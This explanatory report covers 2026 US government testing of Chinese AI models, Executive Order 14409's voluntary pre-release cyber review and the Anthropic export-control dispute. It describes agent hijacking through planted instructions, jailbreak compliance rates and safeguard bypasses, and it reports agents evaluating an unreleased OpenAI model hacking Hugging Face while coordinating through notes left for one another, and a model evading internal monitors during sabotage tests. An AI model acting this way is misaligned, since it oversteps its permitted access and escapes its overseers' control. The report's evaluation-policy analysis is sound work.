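The secret benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at hacking would not reach the order's threshold, so testing for nuclear, chemical and biological risks depends on separate, voluntary arrangements.

CAISI leads the testing for chemical and biological risks under its agreements with developers, with help from the other TRAINS agencies. The Energy Department has the nuclear expertise, although the 2024 memorandum that assigned it the job of testing AI models for nuclear risks is no longer in force.

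The Center for Health Security supports the AI Action Plan's provision for such evaluations and wants the government to focus its limited biosecurity resources on pandemic-level risks first. That would favour testing whether a model helps with the few agents that could spread around the world over testing broad biological knowledge, on which models already outscore people with PhDs.

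## How does the US government evaluate Chinese models?

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so CAISI can download and test them without an agreement. It evaluates how close the models are to American ones, whether American companies can safely build on them, and whether they censor answers or repeat Chinese state narratives. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. For example, a model that is a year behind at mathematics may still be good enough to sort a company's email, but not if it obeys instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message.

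Chinese developers publish little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results by the day of launch. The companies may have run other tests privately.

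### DeepSeek in September 2025

CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* explains that the AI Action Plan led CAISI to evaluate the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) on 19 benchmarks against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Of the four American models, only gpt-oss is open-weight.

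NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, but the performance scores are more mixed. In December 2025, CAISI republished many of them alongside scores for a newer Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved on five of the benchmarks.

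| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting known software flaws (CVE-Bench) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Capture the flag (Cybench) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
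| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

V3.1 was far behind the best American models at hacking, but it beat Opus 4 at mathematics and was level with it in science.

Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive than US ones, despite DeepSeek's reputation for low prices. CAISI compared the cost of completing a task, which depends on both the price of each token and the number of tokens a model uses. GPT-5-mini cost about 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

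The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, to get the agent to follow them instead of its user. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents running on American frontier models. When CAISI sent the models openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

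CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. CAISI called its findings preliminary and limited to the areas it had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

### From Kimi K2 to GLM-5.3

CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI also found that the model's agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points depended heavily on the language of the question. On average, its answers agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic. An evaluator working only in English would have missed most of the censorship, and an American company whose customers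 write in English would encounter much less of it.

In May 2026, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI used item response theory to combine results from tests of hacking, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning into one score per model. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds. If V4 has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

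DeepSeek had reported that V4 matched American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Leaked answers could produce this pattern by raising scores on public tests, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because V4 was also well behind on a capture-the-flag set drawn from public challenges. CAISI estimated V4's score on that set at 32%, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6.

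V4 did better than its predecessor on cost. It was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across all seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Two months later, the gap looked smaller. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares that model, released in June by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), with GPT-5.2, an American model about six months older. GLM-5.2 performed similarly at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. AISI reached a similar estimate for hacking with its own tests, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

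GLM-5.2 was also harder to hijack than earlier Chinese models. None of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, although the American models held out longer against attacks that CAISI's software kept adapting. Its safeguards against misuse were uneven:

- It refused most of 30 cyber requests that CAISI had written to sound plainly malicious.
- It never refused in ten tasks that required it to turn a software flaw into a working attack, because nothing in the wording suggested a crime.
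- It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models, and in more detail.

In July, the American and British institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, only for hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The strongest models achieved the most serious result, the ability to run any code on the target, for 20 flaws on average, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. In The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

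CAISI's latest published evaluation, from September 17, 2026, covers Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with safeguards.

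Outside estimates of the gap in hacking ability vary with the method. Fasano and colleagues judge Z.ai's GLM-5.3 similar to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced about four months earlier, at building complete attacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, combines several cyber benchmarks and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Roughly half a year is a fair summary, but the gap may be shorter for some skills that matter to attackers.

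### Are the comparisons fair?

The result of the September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek depends on which American models it is compared with. GPT-5 is the right comparison for measuring DeepSeek's distance from the frontier, but gpt-oss is a better one for a company that wants to run a model on its own machines, because GPT-5 can't be downloaded. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks that CAISI republished in December and lost only on the two hacking tests.

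CAISI addressed part of this objection in its later evaluations. For V4, it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also published its rule for choosing the model in the cost comparison, which excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 or cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini remained. The rule is sensible, but a comparison with one model is a narrow basis for a claim about cost. CAISI also counted only tasks that both models solved, so the figures leave out money spent on failed attempts.

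A second objection is that CAISI ran GLM-5.2 from downloaded weights on its own cloud servers instead of testing Z.ai's service. CAISI acknowledges that the service could give different results, especially on security and safeguards. In the safeguard tests, CAISI compared GLM-5.2 without any filters to American models with their developers' filters switched on.

Running the weights locally is still the right test for a company that plans to host the model itself, because the company gets only the weights. It also keeps private test questions away from the developer. But it provides no evidence about the developer's own app, including what happens to the data people type into it. CAISI also points out that even for self-hosted models, the safeguard scores are a best case, because users can remove the refusals.

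Poor setup could also have lowered the Chinese models' scores, and CAISI took some care to avoid this. With GLM-5.2, it used the settings Z.ai recommends, reproduced two of the company's published scores, and adopted Z.ai's prompt for mathematics after finding that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The most political objection is that the Commerce Department has an interest in the outcome. It promotes American technology as well as testing its competitors, and it counts low adoption as a shortcoming in rival models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted" when the DeepSeek results came out. Chinese commentators see a pattern in such warnings. *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (虎嗅网, 2026), published on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argues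 in its editors' introduction to a translated American think tank report that Washington's hawks use a variety of "security threats" to lobby for holding China back.

The objection is a good reason to distrust the department's slogans but a weaker reason to distrust CAISI's measurements. CAISI has published results favorable to Chinese models, such as V4's lower costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. AISI and Epoch AI, which do not work for the Commerce Department, found gaps of similar size. Nobody has checked the political tests in the same way, and those tests depend more on the evaluators' judgement about what counts as a state narrative.

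### Weights that nobody can recall

A review before release works only if the developer is willing to wait for it. A Chinese company has no legal duty to submit its model to the US government, and doing so would let a rival government see the model's weaknesses early. Talks between the two countries might eventually change that. For now, the American framework of August 2026 reportedly excludes all open-weight models, including American ones.

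Once a model's weights are public, a bad test result comes too late to prevent their use. People can keep their copies even if the developer deletes the original, and a safety update protects only those who install it.

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai gave selected security partners access during that time and then released the weights under a licence with few restrictions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. So a Chinese developer may accept some delay for its own reasons. But Z.ai chose the length of the delay and the testers, and CAISI's assessment appeared about three weeks after the weights were due.

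CAISI has usually taken several weeks after a model's release to publish its evaluation. It published its results for Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after release, and its GLM-5.2 report is dated 22 days after release. Kimi K3 was an exception because Moonshot launched it as an online service first and planned to publish the weights by July 27. CAISI and its British counterpart released preliminary results on July 23, which gave defenders a few days' warning before the weights were due. The evaluation was narrower, however, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

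The Center for a New American Security's report on Huxiu proposes that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. CAISI could probably run a few automated benchmarks in that time, but three days is too short for long red-teaming or a proper search for backdoors. A quick "no serious problems found" could therefore give companies false confidence.

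The government has more control over who uses a model than over who publishes one. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to keep DeepSeek's technology off their IT systems. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, calls for extending the ban to all AI models from foreign adversaries. The order names only DeepSeek, so it does not cover GLM or Kimi, which have since overtaken the DeepSeek models that CAISI tested.

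### How far American companies have gone

Private companies face no such ban, and some well-known ones have adopted Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, published the results of an investigation into this practice. They began the investigation in April by sending letters to companies (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

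The chairmen's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. The chairmen attribute the trend to low cost, easy customisation and good performance, and they concede that the United States has no open-weight model that can compete on both price and performance.

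The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says Chinese models are already widely used but that their use is hard to track. Their use by three prominent companies is good evidence that the practice has reached the mainstream, but it doesn't show how common the practice is. Download counts don't show this either, since one download can serve millions of customers or sit unused. A company can also adapt a Chinese model, rename it and build it into a product without telling the buyer where it came from.

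The chairmen compare the situation to that of Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecoms equipment makers. American carriers kept buying their products after a congressional warning in 2012, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace them. An AI model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast, but it should be quicker to replace, and the chairmen speak of "months of work". The cost of switching could rise if Chinese developers change their terms. Some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

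Attackers can also use Chinese models against companies that never adopt them. The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If those reports are right, attackers do not need the strongest model, and a six-month gap at the frontier does little to protect such victims.

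Garbarino and Moolenaar make 12 recommendations. They want an American open-weight programme, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The ban depends heavily on that list, because a contractor can't remove a Chinese model it doesn't know is in its software.

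Systematic evaluation would help companies choose between models, but the chairmen warn that ordinary tests may miss differences in how Chinese models behave. Backdoors are the clearest example of what these tests may miss. A company that hosts a Chinese model can reduce the risk from an undetected backdoor by limiting which files, accounts and outside systems the model can reach.

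## How does the 2026 pre-release review work?

Under Executive Order 14409, a company whose model is very good at hacking can voluntarily give it to the US government for up to 30 days before other outside users get it. The company and the government then choose which organisations get it next, before the general public. Officials finished the detailed rules by August 1, 2026, but the White House decided not to publish them, so most of what the public can check is in the order.

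### One model's path through the order

If a company is training a model that looks unusually good at finding software flaws, it can ask the government whether the model is a covered frontier model, meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Asking is voluntary, and the company can do it before training finishes because the White House included models "under development".

Three groups of officials have a part in the answer:

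- The Treasury Secretary, the Secretary of War (through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (through CISA's director) draft the classified benchmarking process and the voluntary framework.
- While drafting, they consult the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary (through NIST's director).
- The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other defence officials.

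The Treasury therefore helps write the rules but has no named role in the decision. NIST has no named role in it either, although its testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

It is unclear whether the NSA's director sets the threshold, rules on each model, or does both, because the sentence that assigns the decision follows one about where to set the threshold. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the sentence as assigning both, which would mean the same official sets the standard and applies it. The company may never learn how its model scored, because the agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate".

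If the model is covered, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Public release comes later, although some news reports describe the 30 days as leading up to it. For example, a company that plans to supply its partners on October 1 could give officials the model on September 1. If the public release follows three weeks after the partner release, the public gets the model on October 22, more than seven weeks after the government did. The order sets no limit on how long the partner stage may last.

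Trump also gave no official the power to approve or reject a launch. Officials cannot use the review section to impose a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". A company could finish the review and release the model despite a warning, unless an agency had some other legal power to stop it. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer could not use it to sue if officials broke the 30-day limit or mishandled the model.

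### What changed from the May draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the executive order on May 21 but cancelled the signing hours beforehand. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) attributes this to an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" getting in the way of the American lead over China.

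The version he signed 12 days later is very similar. The main difference is the length of the government's access, which the draft set at up to 90 days. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

The signed order also gives the Commerce Secretary a formal role. The draft had the other agencies consult NIST's director, while the order names the secretary, acting through the director. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the change adds political authority more than technical expertise.

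Both versions rule out mandatory licensing. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to the FDA, which must approve medicines before companies can sell them. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the shorter window a minor win for the industry but thought companies still had reason to fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### What is known about the August framework

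The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On August 3, a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and the official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies. The statement did not mention whether the classified benchmark was ready.

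The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The White House has not cited security as a reason for keeping the framework secret. The official explained the secrecy by saying that the government need not "broadcast" everything that is unclassified.

White House staff briefed companies on the framework on August 4. Most public information about its contents comes from unnamed people familiar with the briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) has the fullest account.

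| Subject | The order | What people briefed on the framework told reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention | Outside the framework, which does not restrict them once they are public |
| Version to submit | Developers may ask about models under development | As close to public release as possible |
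| Protection of the model | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access |
| Reviewers | The NSA's director decides what is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose them together | No names or criteria |

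If these accounts are right, the framework differs from the order in who it covers. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which a hacking benchmark would not measure. The sources said that neither this term nor "state-of-the-art" had a clear definition. Vague terms let officials adapt as models improve, but they make it hard for a company to predict whether its next model will be covered. The standard for "state-of-the-art" also rises over time, so a model that qualifies in August might not qualify in December.

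The administration was still deciding what NIST and CISA would do in the evaluations when the White House called the framework complete, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (August 12, 2026).

Attempts to obtain the text had not succeeded by the autumn. On August 7, the nonprofit Protect Democracy asked four federal offices for the framework, the names of participating companies and the legal basis for the review. It sued on September 1. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) states that none of the offices had produced any records by then. The Office of the National Cyber Director had replied that it needed more than 20 days because of limited resources.

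A week later, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked Trump to publish the framework. In their letter, the groups accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold parts of it (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

### Which companies and models have taken part

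The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies in the process. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that several smaller companies also attended the August 4 meeting. Companies that attended have heard the rules but may not have submitted a model.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through an early form of the review before the framework existed. In June 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. Under the order, the heads of those two offices advise the NSA's director but do not make the decision.

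OpenAI complied on June 26 by opening a preview to around 20 organisations that it did not name, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", The Decoder reported. OpenAI launched the model fully on July 9, the day after news that the administration had given its approval.

Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 instead came under government control through a Commerce Department export order in June.

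GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, is the clearest known case since officials completed the framework. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed the model and called the review a "productive process". OpenAI gave the model first to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

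Altman confirmed that a review took place but gave Axios no dates or results, so his statement doesn't show how demanding it was. It is also unclear whether the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" under its own safety policy, but that rating has no official standing under the order.

### Why join a voluntary scheme?

A company that joins accepts a delay and lets outsiders handle its most valuable product. In return, it finds out early how the government will treat the model, and it may get help from experts who know about attacks it has never seen. A source quoted in Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Just Security similarly argues that companies usually accept voluntary regulation out of self-interest.

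Altman gave a public-spirited reason, saying that working closely with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere would become more important as models reach "a quite significant level of capability". Both motives may be real, since a company that fears its model could cause a disaster also has a commercial reason to prevent one.

Critics argue that companies join because they are afraid to refuse. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". Its main evidence is that OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export order forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion in June, before officials had finished the framework.

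The threat of a forced withdrawal can persuade a company to volunteer for review even if a withdrawal isn't very likely. Suppose a company thinks that refusing a 30-day review carries a one-in-three chance of losing 90 days of sales later. Its expected loss is 30 days of sales either way, but a forced withdrawal would also embarrass it and anger its customers, so a cautious company would choose the review.

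Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But Altman announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6 as "bad news", and OpenAI said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor. Altman's warmer words about the Astra review in September may mean that it went more smoothly, but they are weak evidence because a company that needs the government's goodwill has good reason to praise it.

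Senator Bernie Sanders made the opposite complaint, that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". He and the critics of hidden licensing could each be right about different companies. Officials have strong informal influence over a large developer that sells to the government and fears another export order, but much less over a company with few government customers, which might refuse a review because its model is dangerous.

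The scheme could also lead to a mandatory one. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the benchmark as groundwork for such a system, which would need a way to measure when a model becomes dangerous. Congress could build on the benchmark if it works, but legislators would first need to see enough of it to judge whether it does.

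### Who gets early access, and who decides?

The trusted partner stage is meant to give defenders a head start. If a new model can find thousands of flaws in common software, the organisations that maintain the software can use the model to patch those flaws before criminals have access to it. The order's stated purposes for early access are to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

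A preview for 20 organisations can't include many of the rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities that the order mentions elsewhere. They could still benefit if the partners include companies whose software they use, since one patch can protect thousands of hospitals that never use the model. A hospital with direct access would also need staff who know how to use the model safely. Security is therefore a good reason to start with major software makers, even though this favours companies that are already large.

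Patches then have to reach users. The order makes a vulnerability clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, responsible for coordinating this. The administration launched the clearinghouse on July 14, 2026, under the name Gold Eagle. According to Protect Democracy, information sharing depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies that share such information some legal protection. That protection was due to expire on September 30, and a senior official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without an extension. Congress was still debating an extension when Protect Democracy filed its motion.

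Early access is also commercially valuable, because a bank that gets a model a month before its rivals can use it for more than security. Liu points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and proposes that NIST publish some based on what an organisation does. An official list might include companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software.

The Center for American Progress warns that the administration could show political favouritism, for example by giving the Republican National Committee early access before an election and denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but without public criteria or a public list of partners, outsiders would have trouble noticing if it did.

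The White House has given no detailed reason for keeping the partners secret. One possible reason is that hackers would target organisations known to have an unreleased model, which would justify withholding names but not criteria.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. Britain's AISI still had early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it tested shortly before the model's release in November. It is unknown whether AISI received the model as a trusted partner or through a separate arrangement with OpenAI.

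### Smaller and open-weight developers

Smaller developers left out of the review avoid the delay and the cost of high-security storage, which helps them catch up with the leaders. The administration can reasonably argue that it should spend its limited testing time on the most capable models, and Trump's stated aim in the order is to avoid burdening innovation.

But many of these developers don't know the rules. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies from its conversations. A start-up that expects to reach the frontier next year can't plan for a security standard that only its competitors have read. Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signers also fear "regulatory capture", in which the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

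*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a second worry, that customers will prefer models that look "government-approved". A hospital choosing between two products might reasonably pick the one federal experts have tested, even if the other is just as safe. Some open-weight developers told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model. The government could solve much of this by publishing the standard and letting any developer ask for a ruling.

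Excluding open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. Developers cannot recall these models once people have downloaded them, so only a test before release can prevent misuse.

Open-weight models trail the best closed models at hacking by only about half a year. If the NSA keeps its threshold fixed, an open-weight model will probably pass it about half a year after the first closed model does. This weakens the best argument for excluding open-weight models, which is that they are less capable. Campus Technology observes that the distinction between open and closed models becomes harder to defend as open models approach the frontier.

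Politics may explain the choice better. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that officials appear to worry less about Chinese competitors than about a few closed-model companies dominating the market. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the exclusion could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". Any boost is probably small, since a review takes at most 30 days, which is only part of a lead of several months.

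Excluding open-weight models mainly means losing reviews of American ones, whose developers might well have agreed to them. Chinese open-weight models would not have been reviewed even if the framework had covered them. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models, because it depends on cooperation.

### Is 30 days enough?

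Thirty days is long enough for many hacking tests; AISI's November tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. Expert red-teaming takes longer. Reflection's outside testers spent 1,500 hours on its Beam model, which is almost four weeks of full-time work for ten people.

Studies of what people can do with a model often take too long to fit in the review period. The largest American trial of novices in a biology laboratory gave its volunteers eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. If the framework's "national security risks" include biological weapons, reviewers will have to rely on quicker, less direct tests for them.

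If testers find a dangerous flaw in the safeguards on day 25, the developer has five days to fix it before the partners are due to receive the model. The order does not require the developer to wait or the government to test the fixed version.

The reported request for near-final models makes this harder, but it is reasonable because a test of an early version may not apply to the finished product, as AISI's different results for two versions of Claude Mythos Preview suggest. Reviewers could avoid much of the problem by testing an early version and then running a shorter check on the final one. The order allows this, because developers can approach the government while a model is still under development.

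Developers want a short review because models lose their lead quickly. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, which is growth of about 16% in 30 days and 55% in 90. The May draft could therefore have kept a model from customers until it was noticeably behind newer ones. Delay also weakens security if defenders outside the partner group must go without the best tools.

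The number of reviewers may matter more than the number of days, because a longer window would do little for an understaffed team with three other models waiting. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks apart. At that rate, if every major model got a full 30 days, OpenAI's models alone would keep a review team busy for more than half the year. CISA is one of the three agencies that must build the tests, and the Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration has cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

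### Models at work before their release

Companies often use a new model themselves for weeks or months before they sell it. The government's access period under the order is tied to a release, so it never begins for a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use. The company could still voluntarily consult the government about a model under development.

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked the AI model repository Hugging Face. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents evaluating an unreleased model got stuck on security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes became a kind of message board where agents shared partial exploits and divided up work. A review in the last 30 days before a launch could easily have come too late to prevent the hack.

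The framework may address part of the problem. Axios' sources said that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, but Axios does not specify whose employees. The order mentions insider risk in connection with models held by the government, so the limit could instead apply to federal workers. Even if Nolan is right, the limit would apply only during the review. A strict limit could also backfire, because the developer's engineers need to use the model to fix the problems reviewers find.

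Developers can point to their own controls. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists several for Astra, including stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies, monitoring of everything the model does, and an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as intended) that can block internal use. These controls apply earlier than the government's review. However, OpenAI designs the tests and judges the results itself, and it found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. The government would provide an outside check if it had access to a model before the company's staff started using it widely, but developers would have to offer that access.

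## Can the US government stop a model's release?

Executive Order 14409 gives no official the power to block a model. But ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use. The controls lasted 18 days, and no court decided whether they were legal.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

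On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the limits were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, the law firm Spencer Fane writes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

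Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the finding was.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

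Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had turned up minor flaws that were already known. When it later tried the same tasks on other models, many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report.

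Anthropic's claim about other models is the easier one to check because Anthropic named the models, but the company also had a great deal of money at stake. Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act has some outside support. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Both accounts could be largely true, because a company that thinks a finding is trivial has little reason to withdraw its best product, and officials who think the finding is serious will see its refusal as reckless.

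### What Anthropic changed and promised

On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for its own foreign employees and a list of approved organisations. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable.

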